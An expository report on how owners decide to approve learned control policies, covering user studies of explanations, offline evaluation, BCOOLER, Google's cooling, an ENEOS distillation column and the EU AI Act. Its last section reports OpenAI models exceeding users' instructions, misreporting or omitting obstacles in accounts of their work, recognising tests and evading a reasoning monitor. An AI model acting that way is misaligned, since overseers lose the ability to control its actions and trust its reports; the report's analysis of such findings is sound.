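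Amitai and colleagues tested whether people could work out a policy's goals. They trained three simulated drivers with different rewards for speed, changing lanes and keeping to the right-hand lane, and asked crowd workers which of two aims each driver prioritised. In the first study, they analysed responses from 115 people, each of whom saw one type of explanation.

| Shown to participants | Correct answers | Confidence (1 to 5) | Satisfaction (1 to 7) |
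|---|---|---|---|
| Selected clips only | 31% | – | 5.40 |
| Clips with an alternative future | 42% | 4.04 | 4.90 |
| Clips with reward bars | 45% | 3.80 | 5.06 |
| All of these | 64% | 4.03 | 5.29 |

People who saw an alternative future without the bars were just as confident as people who saw both, but they were right much less often. The group with the fewest correct answers reported the highest satisfaction, though the differences in satisfaction and confidence were not statistically significant. If an owner said that an explanation was clear and that she now felt confident, this would therefore be poor evidence that she had understood the policy.

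In a second study, 49 people tried all three explanations. They again did best with the combination, answering 63% of questions correctly, yet 53% of them ranked it last. Most ranked the alternative futures first, although participants answered only 40% of questions correctly with that explanation. Amitai and colleagues describe each explanation on its own as better than guessing. But if every question had two possible answers, as their example does, guessing would have averaged 50%, more than participants scored with either explanation alone.

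### Telling a better policy from a worse one

An owner can misunderstand much of a policy and still decide correctly whether to deploy it. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) tested such decisions more directly by showing people critical states, which are situations where, by the policy's estimates, the best action would do much better than an average one.

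Their first experiment used the video game Pong and 72 crowd workers. Some heard only that the policy won 95% of its games, while others saw a set of situations that it supposedly treated as critical. The researchers built these sets by hand so that each contained at most one kind of error. When a situation showed the policy making the wrong move, people trusted it much less and were less willing to deploy it. When the set left out a critical situation, which implied that the policy did not treat it as critical, their ratings did not fall significantly.

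People seem to react more readily to a mistake they can see than to an omission. The refrigeration engineer would probably object to a clip of the policy switching off a chiller in a heatwave, but she might not notice that no clip covered frequent compressor starts.

In the second experiment, Huang and colleagues trained two policies to steer a car on a simulated motorway. The better one crashed once every 700 steps on average and the worse one once every 640. The worse policy also failed in some simple traffic situations that the better one could handle. Sixty crowd workers judged both policies after seeing either ten critical states from each, a random selection of states, or a one-minute recording. They then said how likely they would be to take over in particular situations.

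Participants who had seen critical states were significantly more likely to take over from the worse policy than from the better one. The other two groups showed no such difference. The critical-states group also tended to rate the better policy higher for trust, but that difference was not significant, so the researchers would have found little from ratings alone.

This is good evidence that the right examples can help people distinguish policies, with two reservations. People who saw critical states were also less likely than the other groups to take over from either policy, so some of the effect was to reassure people about both policies, including the worse driver. The main analysis also combined seven situations, so it does not show that people took over in the ones where the policy would have failed.

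A plant owner faces a similar choice whenever engineers retrain a policy and propose replacing the old one. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) studied this choice with 280 crowd workers, who corrected a program that collected coloured balls on a grid and had to avoid lava. After each of five rounds, the system proposed the ready-made policy that best matched the corrections. It had warned participants that an update could make the program worse.

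A control group got the new policy automatically. The other groups watched the old and new policies side by side and chose between them. One group saw the policies on the board it had just corrected, another on a random board, and a third on the board where the two policies' scores differed most.

Some updates failed to improve the average score over 18 boards. People who saw the board with the greatest difference judged these updates correctly 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for people who saw the familiar board. About 35% of updates in the control group were of this kind. At that rate, people shown the familiar board would wrongly adopt about 20 of every 100 updates, and people shown the board with the greatest difference would wrongly adopt about 10.

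People judged performance on the familiar board better when they saw that board. When an update had helped there, they recognised the improvement 90% of the time, compared with 78% for those who saw the greatest difference. Showing only a familiar case could easily mislead an owner. If she complains about an overheated afternoon and the engineers show her the new policy handling the same afternoon well, she has good evidence about that afternoon but little about the rest of the year.

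Average satisfaction ratings again did not distinguish the methods, at 4.98 for the familiar board and 4.90 for the greatest difference. A choice participants made at the end was more informative: they could earn a bonus by playing a round themselves or letting the program play it. The greatest-difference group was the only one in which people who chose the program had significantly better programs than people who did not.

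However, the system found the most revealing board by scoring both policies with the game's true scoring rule, so it could simply have told participants which policy had the higher average. On a real plant, a demonstration would be more valuable if it showed the owner something the score leaves out, such as one corner of the top floor getting too hot. Solomon and colleagues did not test this, because their score included everything that mattered.

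### Doctors and treatment advice

Crowd workers may need explanations to supply knowledge that experts already have, or may lack the knowledge to use the explanations. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) tested 86 intensive-care doctors with a median of 11 years' clinical experience. The advice came from the AI Clinician, the sepsis treatment policy that Festor and colleagues had checked for hazardous doses.

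Each doctor prescribed fluid and vasopressor for 16 patients on a computer. In some cases, they saw only the patient's details. In others, they also saw the doses that other doctors had chosen, the AI's recommended doses, or the recommendation with an explanation of which patient variables had been most important to it. The researchers then compared the prescribed doses with those that doctors had chosen for the same patients without extra information.

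| Extra information | Average change in fluid (mL an hour) | Average change in vasopressor (µg/kg a minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI recommendation | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The recommendation changed prescriptions substantially, but adding an explanation did not increase its influence. The changes varied a lot between cases, so the explanation may still have had a modest effect. Nagendran and colleagues also suggest that the recommendation alone may already have persuaded everyone willing to follow it.

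The study measures reliance but cannot show whether it was warranted, because nobody knows the right dose for these patients. A doctor who moved towards the recommendation may have improved the treatment or made it worse. If an explanation leads doctors to follow good advice more often and bad advice less often, its average influence could be zero even though it is very useful.

The same problem affects one of the paper's other conclusions. Doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations at about 2 out of 5, and these ratings did not correlate with how closely they followed the explained advice. Nagendran and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt self-reports. That may be right, and it fits the results with crowd workers. But a doctor can also find an explanation useful because it gives her a reason to reject the advice. Several participants said the variables in the explanations did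 not seem physiologically plausible, which could have been a good reason for doubt.

Earlier studies that the paper reviews are more concerning. In one, explanations increased the influence of an AI's advice, but their quality made no difference. In another, on a tool for choosing psychiatric medication, explanations did not protect clinicians from deliberately bad recommendations. The first result is what one would expect if explanations reassure people mainly by being there.

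Later simulation studies by the same group included recommendations that were known to be unsafe. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, physicians examined a mannequin, looked through the patient's data and prescribed treatment for the next hour. Doctors who tried out the six cases beforehand agreed with the researchers' safe and unsafe labels 93% of the time. The labels provide a standard for judging mistakes, which the 2023 experiment lacked.

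*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025) reports that physicians changed their prescription in 105 of 228 trials (46%) after seeing the AI's suggestion. Their first doses varied widely. But physicians whose first dose was further from the average were not significantly more likely to accept an unsafe recommendation, so a hospital could not use unusual prescribing to predict who would accept one.

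More recent evidence suggests that experts can correct a poor policy without a detailed explanation of it. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) first compared an AI system's recommendations with the treatment that 6,928 patients had received. The recommendations were better overall but significantly worse in complex cases. The study then gave 228 US critical-care physicians six complex decisions, with one of three types of advice that differed in how much of the reasoning they left to the physicians.

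Physicians who received simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time. They would have done so only 31.8% of the time if they had always followed the advice, so they did not follow weak recommendations blindly. Physicians who received less prescriptive advice chose the best treatment 42.9% of the time, so leaving experts more of the reasoning did not automatically lead to better decisions. Neither comparison is with physicians who had no advice, so these figures don't show that the AI helped.

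The system performed better on average than the original doctors, so a hospital manager who saw only that average when deciding whether to approve the system would have had no warning about the complex cases.

### What people ask for

Even if an explanation does not improve decisions, people may refuse to use a system without one. For *Decisions that Explain Themselves* (2022), Wu, Yan and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners who often used explanation methods with reinforcement learning. The practitioners worked on recommender systems, game programs, research, a wind farm and self-driving cars.

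The experts wanted explanations to find faulty decisions, understand the limits of their methods and help end users trust a system appropriately. One expert had used explanations to find out why a self-driving car often collided with other cars on roundabouts. They showed that the car treated each roundabout as a junction with missing traffic lights, so the team built a separate module for roundabouts.

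Another practitioner said it was hard to tell a bad decision from a good one too sophisticated for people to follow. A third hoped to settle such cases by checking for "a persuasive reasoning behind each decision". That test could accept a bad decision that comes with a persuasive reason or reject a good one that comes with a strange reason. The practitioners had also encountered poor explanations. One described a decision tree that gave only obvious reasons for simple actions in a game and plainly wrong ones for complicated actions.

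Wu and colleagues then built a tool that explains actions in ordinary language and lets users change the policy's observations to see how it responds. They tested it with seven developers and seven end users. The developers found 20.9% more faults and limitations than with an existing method, and people working alongside a policy performed 25.1% better in a driving task and 16.9% better in a strategy game. These are good measures because they concern what people achieved, but a trial of 14 people by the tool's own designers is weak evidence of how large the benefit would be elsewhere.

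Heider, Stegherr and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Classifier Systems for Self-Explaining Socio-Technical-Systems*, asked a wider range of people what they wanted. REHAU, a plastics manufacturer, was planning an assistant to recommend settings for its machines. The assistant would use supervised learning, not reinforcement learning, but its operators would similarly have to decide whether to accept a machine's choice. After a pilot interview with the company's director of smart factory, the researchers interviewed two people with long experience in the plants and two from the data department.

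| Role | What the interviewees thought it needed |
|---|---|
| Operator | Two or three sentences, on request; no graphs or formulas |
| Team leader | Text and graphs, but perhaps nothing while production is on schedule |
| Process engineer | Detailed tools, especially for decisions that went wrong; at most 15 to 20 rules in the whole model |
| Production manager | Dashboards and the causes of errors; overall performance matters more than single predictions |
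| Data scientist | A transparent model if it performs well enough, otherwise thorough testing |

The production manager, who is responsible for the whole plant's output, is the closest of these to a product owner. The interviewees thought such a manager would want to understand errors to prevent them, but would be pragmatic about the model's transparency. The head of the data department thought the company could deploy a well-tested model even if the model itself was not transparent.

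This does not fit the 2019 claim very well, because the demand for detailed explanations at REHAU came mainly from engineers. An owner there might be confident in the model because a process engineer had examined it and told her it was sound. Explanations would still matter, but their effect would depend on whether the engineer could spot a fault and whether the owner would listen.

Five interviews at one company can't settle the question. The interviewees were imagining an assistant that did not yet exist, and those who spoke for the operators had since moved to other jobs. What people ask for is also an uncertain guide to what will help them. Amitai and colleagues, for example, found that most of their participants ranked the most effective explanation last.

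### How close these people are to an owner

None of these experiments had someone responsible for a real system decide whether a policy could run it. Each group of participants resembles product owners in some ways but not in others.

| Participants | What they share with an owner | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Students in the study by Anderson and colleagues | No training in machine learning | Responsibility for a system; a decision about whether to use the policy |
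| Crowd workers in the studies by Huang and colleagues and Solomon and colleagues | A choice between trusting a policy and taking over or rejecting it | Long experience of the task; serious consequences if they choose badly |
| Doctors in the study by Nagendran and colleagues | Professional knowledge and responsibility in their normal work | A decision about the whole policy, since they judged one prescription at a time |
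| Practitioners interviewed by Wu and colleagues | Experience of real projects | Distance from the technology, since they develop it themselves |
| Staff interviewed by Heider and colleagues | Responsibility for machines and production | A working policy to judge |

The doctors are better stand-ins for operators, such as the technician who has to accept or override the policy's next action, than for owners. An owner such as the head of facilities has to judge how the policy will behave over thousands of actions, most of which she will never see. The crowd workers who accepted or rejected an update faced a decision more like hers, but they had far less at stake and had only just learned the game.

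A real owner might do better than the students and crowd workers in the experiments. She has more time, can consult the refrigeration engineer, and can insist on a trial before committing. She might also do worse, because she may already have paid for the project or promised savings to her own superiors. She might then welcome a plausible explanation mainly because it justifies the decision she wants to make. The experiments don't show which effect would be stronger.

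A direct test would be fairly simple. Engineers could prepare several policies in a simulator and plant a realistic fault in half of them. Facility managers would then decide which policies to approve, some using only performance reports and others using explanations as well. The researchers would compare how often each group approved the sound policies and the faulty ones. The researchers would need several managers and more than a couple of policies, because a manager who guessed at random on one sound policy and one faulty one would get both right a quarter of the time.

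## How deployment is approved

Deployment approval is the decision that a policy may act on a real system, together with the conditions attached. The head of facilities in the office building might approve a learned cooling policy on these terms:

| Part of the approval | Example |
|---|---|
| Scope | Water temperatures and pumps, but not the number of chillers |
| Duration | Alternate days from April to June |
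| Supervision | A technician on site, and a weekly review with the refrigeration engineer |
| Fallback | The rule-based controller takes over within a minute |
| Grounds for withdrawal | Supply water above 45 °F for fifteen minutes, or two complaints from the same floor in a week |

The conditions affect how sure she has to be. Suppose a sound policy would save €20,000 over the trial and a faulty one would cost €180,000 in damage and lost rent. If p is the probability that the policy is sound, approval pays on average when

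20,000 · p > 180,000 · (1 − p)

which means that p must be above 0.9. If a fast fallback would limit the damage to €20,000, p only has to be above 0.5. She knows no more about the policy than before, but slightly better than even odds are now enough.

Taylor likewise describes the decision to deploy as a human judgement of risk and reward, and lists how best to evaluate a policy beforehand as an open question.

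### The argument for explanation

The 2019 claim that experts need enough explanation to be confident in deploying a policy depends on three premises:

1. Owners approve only policies that they are confident in.
2. They can be confident in a policy only if they understand it.
3. They can understand it only if somebody explains it to them.

If all three are true, approval requires explanation. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues offer some support for the second. They say that owners and operators need reassurance about a controller's intentions, especially if it finds an unexpected way to run the system, and that people must be able to trace an error to its origin.

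Another passage in the same paper suggests a way around the second premise. According to the paper, owners often decide whether to grant access based on the first policy's performance, because the system must usually reach a minimum level. An owner who applies such a threshold needs a performance figure she trusts, and she can trust it without knowing how the policy works. The difficulty is that she wants the figure before the policy has run.

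### Estimating results from old records

Offline evaluation uses data from another controller to estimate how a new policy would perform. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues list several methods. The simplest, importance sampling, gives more weight to records that resemble what the new policy would do.

Suppose the old controller started one chiller on eight of ten similar mornings, using 100 kWh each time, and two chillers on the other two mornings, using 90 kWh. The new policy would start one chiller 40% of the time and two chillers 60% of the time. The weight of each record is

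probability of the action under the new policy / probability under the old controller

or 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for a morning with one chiller and 0.6/0.2 = 3 for a morning with two. The estimated energy use is

(8 × 0.5 × 100 + 2 × 3 × 90) / 10 = 94 kWh

More than half of that figure comes from two mornings. If both happened to be cool, the estimate flatters the new policy.

Over a sequence of decisions, the weights multiply. If the new policy is 1.25 times as likely as the old controller to take each recorded action, a day of 96 decisions gets a weight of 1.25^96, or about two billion, and that one day can outweigh all the others. This is one reason why offline evaluation becomes harder as the two policies differ more, a problem Dulac-Arnold and colleagues warn about.

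The direct method instead learns a model of the plant and uses it to predict the new policy's results. If the model wrongly predicts 100 kWh for any number of chillers, its estimate for the new policy will also be 100 kWh. A doubly robust estimate starts from the model's estimate and corrects it using the model's errors on the records, weighted as before. Here the model's predictions are correct for the eight mornings with one chiller and 10 kWh too high for the other two. The correction is 2 × 3 × (−10) / 10 = −6 kWh, which brings the estimate back to 94 kWh.

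None of these methods would have helped much with the logs of BCOOLER's rigid old controller. If the controller never started two chillers in a given situation, the importance weight for that action requires dividing by zero, and there are no records to correct a model with. A simulator can fill the gap if it is accurate enough. Luo and colleagues had no such simulator, and the one in Darmstadt predicted an 18% saving that the real network did not achieve.

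### Trying a policy on the live plant

In shadow running, the policy receives live readings and a computer records its choices, while the old controller stays in control. BCOOLER's design allowed this because the program could send recommendations before an operator switched on AI control.

Shadow running can show whether the software works with real sensors, whether the policy always finds a permitted action, and where its choices differ from the old controller's. It can't show what the policy's choices would lead to. A policy that lets the building warm up slightly every hour would look harmless, because the old controller would keep cooling the building down again.

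In an advisory stage, the policy recommends an action and a person decides whether to carry it out. This produces real results, but only for the recommendations that people accept. For example, if a technician rejects every recommendation to switch off a chiller, six months of good results provide no evidence about the effects of switching one off.

A live comparison gives the best evidence about average performance. The team alternated between BCOOLER and the old controller for three months, and BCOOLER's measured saving grew over that time. Luo and colleagues suggest that this may be because BCOOLER learned a better model, software fixes helped, or autumn weather left more room for improvement. The team also retrained BCOOLER's model every day. The headline saving therefore measures a system that was retrained and repaired over three months, not a fixed policy that an owner could approve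 and leave unchanged.

Three months is also too short to reveal rare faults. Because control alternated daily, BCOOLER ran on only about 45 days. A fault with a 1% chance of appearing on any given day would have about a 64% chance (0.99^45) of never appearing in that time.

A fallback makes it safer to collect evidence about whether the policy is any good, but it doesn't provide that evidence itself. The owner should test the fallback too. If it never took over during the trial, a technician could trigger it on purpose on a mild day to find out whether it works.

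### BCOOLER's release test

Daily retraining means that somebody, or some test, has to decide again and again whether a new model may take over. BCOOLER's team based that decision mainly on its tests of the relationships that refrigeration experts had described, which compared a model's predicted response to a changed setting with the expected one. The number of such tests soon grew too large for anyone to review by hand, so the team averaged them:

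score = average over relationships of (average of |predicted change − expected change| / scale)

The scale makes different quantities comparable. For most relationships, it is the standard deviation of the expected trend. For energy use, the team chose a constant by hand because most of the variation came from the weather.

Suppose the experts expect raising a chiller's target by half a degree to save 6 kW, and the scale is 10 kW. A model that predicts a saving of 4 kW scores |4 − 6|/10 = 0.2, where lower is better. A model that ignores the setting predicts no change and scores 0.6.

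The average penalised models that did not use their settings, but it could still hide a serious error. Suppose there are 40 relationships. A model that is off by 0.2 on all of them scores 0.2, while one that is off by 0.1 on 38 of them and by 2.0 on the other two scores 0.195. The second model has the better score, although it may be badly wrong about two pumps. A maximum permitted error for each relationship would prevent this.

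Each individual test result was an explanation, at least for an engineer, because it showed the model's prediction of how the plant would respond to a particular change, much as the response curves for the compressed-air policy did. The average score of 0.195 was not an explanation, because nobody can tell from it why BCOOLER runs an extra cooling tower.

The test mostly replaced explanation in the release decision. Experts explained the plant to the engineers, and a program checked whether each new model was consistent with what they had said. In the 2019 claim, by contrast, engineers explain the algorithm to experts. The approach needs experts just as much, but before the model exists, and one set of their answers can be used to check hundreds of models.

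The test was a limited basis for approval because it covered only the model's predictions, while BCOOLER's behaviour also depended on its constraints, hand-written chiller rules and exploratory choices. A model could also have scored worse for discovering something true that the experts didn't know.

When the team later analysed BCOOLER's decisions, they found, for example, that it often made the cooling towers work harder than the old controller did. This used more power in the towers but saved even more in the chillers, because the water reaching them was colder. An owner could easily understand this explanation, but nobody had worked it out until BCOOLER was already controlling the plant.

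### From advice to control in Google's data centres

Google moved from an advisory system to direct control between 2016 and 2018. Most of what is known about the decision comes from the companies that built the system.

*DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) announced the advisory version. In Google's own account of the test, the team switched the recommendations on and off at a live data centre and reported a 40% cut in the energy used for cooling. Additional neural networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour to check that the recommendations would not break an operating limit. Data-centre managers decided whether to follow the recommendations, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018).

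Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, say that the move to direct control began with the operators. The operators had learned some new practices from the recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines, but carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. They wanted to know whether they could get similar savings without the manual work.

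The approval came with strict conditions. The program had to work within a narrower range than it might have used, which reduced the savings. It discarded low-confidence actions and checked the rest against the operators' limits. The local control system then checked them against its own limits. If the program broke a constraint, control switched automatically to a neutral state, and operators could return to the old rules at any time.

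Gamble and Gao report that energy per unit of cooling improved by 12% at launch and by about 30% after nine months, compared with performance before AI control. This before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than BCOOLER's alternating days, because the weather, the load or the equipment may also have changed. The 40% reported in 2016 and the 30% reported in 2018 use different measures, so the lower figure doesn't mean that direct control worked less well.

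The case fits the first premise, because operators who ask for automatic control presumably have some confidence in it. It only partly supports the second. The operators must have learned something about how the system behaved from two years of its recommendations. But Gamble and Gao list eight mechanisms meant to make the system safe and reliable, and none of them explains a decision to a person. The system also kept surprising people after it took control. One operator was amazed that it had learned to make colder water than normal in winter to save energy.

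Google is also an unusual owner, because it developed the system with DeepMind, a company in the same group. An outside customer has less access to the engineers and more reason to doubt their promises.

### A distillation column in Japan

ENEOS Materials, which makes synthetic rubber, was an outside customer of Yokogawa, which makes industrial control systems. The two companies announced that a learned controller would officially run a distillation column at an ENEOS chemical plant (Yokogawa, 2023). Based on a search of public sources, they called this the first formal adoption of reinforcement learning for direct control of a plant. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026) adds an account by Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS, but Yokogawa sponsored the article, so neither source is independent.

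The column purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Conventional automatic control could not keep the liquid level steady while making full use of waste heat, so operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes. ENEOS chose this task and kept conventional controllers where they worked well. The policy then passed through several stages.

| Stage | Who set the valves | Evidence |
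|---|---|---|
| Training in a simulator built from plant data | The policy, in simulation only | Engineers checked its actions, its safety and its likely energy savings |
| Six months of recommendations | Operators, who typed in the settings they accepted | The policy's advice in real conditions |
| 35 days in early 2022 | The policy | No manual takeover and no product outside the specification |
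| Field test until March 2023 | The policy | Stable control while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C, and after changes to the plant during a maintenance shutdown |
| Formal adoption | The policy | More than four years of operation in all, without problems related to the model, according to Sakura |

During the 35-day test, the policy replaced more than 3,000 rounds of valve adjustments. The test took place entirely in winter, so the longer test is more informative about summer. The companies report about 40% less steam use than under manual control. BCOOLER's team alternated its policy with the old controller, but the companies did not alternate theirs with the operators, so other changes at the plant may account for part of the saving.

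As at Google, the approval limited the effects of a mistake. Fixed rules restricted the policy's actions, operators could stop the policy and return to conventional control, and the plant's existing alarms and automatic safety cut-outs stayed active. Sakura's principle was that the AI model should never be "the only safety barrier".

This case best supports the second premise. If the policy's behaviour was hard to explain or its energy benefit was unclear, the team went back to training, so a policy in effect had to be understandable to be approved. Sakura also says that the long period of recommendations helped operators understand and trust the model.

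This case gives little support to the third premise. Engineers judged the policy using plant data and their own knowledge of the process, and operators learned about it by watching its recommendations for half a year. Neither account mentions attribution charts, reward bars or any other explanation method. There were only two valves to adjust, so watching may have been enough. Learning this way would be harder with BCOOLER, which chose 12 settings every five minutes.

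This kind of understanding depends on people who know what sensible behaviour looks like. ENEOS's production technology director mentions the retirement of experienced staff as one of the industry's problems. Automation helps replace their work, but the company may later have fewer people who can judge whether a retrained policy makes sense.

### Safety cases and European law

An owner can record the grounds for an approval in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long used safety cases in industries such as nuclear power and railways. For the cooling policy, the main claim might be that it will not let the building overheat during the trial. The engineers would then divide this into smaller claims and attach evidence to each:

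- The limits are the right ones, because the refrigeration engineer has compared them with the old controller's records.
- The policy keeps to the limits, because it did so in simulated heatwaves and in shadow running.
- The fallback will catch a failure in time, because the technician has triggered it under load.
- All of this will still be true after retraining, because each new model must pass the release test.

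The last claim is particularly hard to support for reinforcement learning, because a retrained policy may act differently and meet untested situations. The owner could accept the first three claims but reject the fourth, approving only the current version and requiring a new decision after each retraining. A safety case shows her which claim she would be taking on trust, though it doesn't guarantee that the evidence is good.

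In the European Union, the AI Act will make some conditions compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk. Such systems include safety components in the supply of heating or electricity, and AI in many medical devices. Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, resist relying on it too much, override it and stop it.

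These duties do not apply yet because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them when it entered into force in July 2026, as the National Law Review reported that month. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems built into regulated products. A device that recommends doses for sepsis would probably count as high-risk, but a program that only saves energy in an office building probably would not.

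The law is closer to the second premise than to the third. It requires overseers to be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, but does not specify whether they do so through charts, instructions, training or experience.

### The release that OpenAI called off

Refusals to deploy also show what product owners look for. In late September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a language model that can carry out long tasks on a computer. The release had been due in October, according to Gizchina's *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026). OpenAI is both the developer and the product owner of its Astra models, which it trains partly by reinforcement learning.

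OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved. In tests, it could go beyond users' instructions and give inaccurate reports of its work, according to Kapoor (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Release After Safety Concerns*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it told users about what it had done. People can decide not to release a model that exceeds its instructions without knowing why it does so.

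The previous version, GPT-6 Astra, had done well on a similar test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the test, which measures whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. By the company's own figures, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. That perfect score evidently did not guarantee that the next version would stay within its authority. Retraining creates the same difficulty on a plant.

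OpenAI continued to release other models. In October it released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that Terra is more likely than its predecessor to stay within scope and to be honest about obstacles. On 17 November, the date on its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), OpenAI published the safety findings for a new Astra and a lighter model called Sol, and released both. The new Astra succeeded GPT-6.1 Astra less than two months after the refusal.

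Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 with tighter default limits on risky cybersecurity requests, which made the models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for legitimate security work. OpenAI also built Control Room, a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them, before using the new Astra more widely inside the company. OpenAI had briefly paused training of its most capable systems, and Bloomberg reports that it resumed only after cutting off their internet access.

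Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that both models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend), but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. Honest reporting was one of the two areas in which GPT-6.1 Astra, the shelved model, had fallen short. OpenAI compared the new models with GPT-6 Astra, so the finding doesn't show whether they are better or worse than GPT-6.1 Astra.

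This is evidence against the first two premises in their simple form. OpenAI approved models with a known weakness, so it did not require full confidence in every aspect of their behaviour. According to Infobae, it was still investigating what caused the omissions, so it did not fully understand the weakness. Limits and monitoring may have made the remaining risk acceptable to the company. Commercial pressure may also have contributed, since Bloomberg notes that OpenAI was raising money and that its rival Anthropic was days from a stock-market debut.

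A language model that can tell a test from real use may behave better in the test, a problem for approval that a chiller controller does not raise. The new Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading a monitor that reads its written reasoning. If a model does behave better in tests, good results before release are weaker evidence than they look, and more depends on whether supervision such as Control Room catches bad behaviour afterwards.
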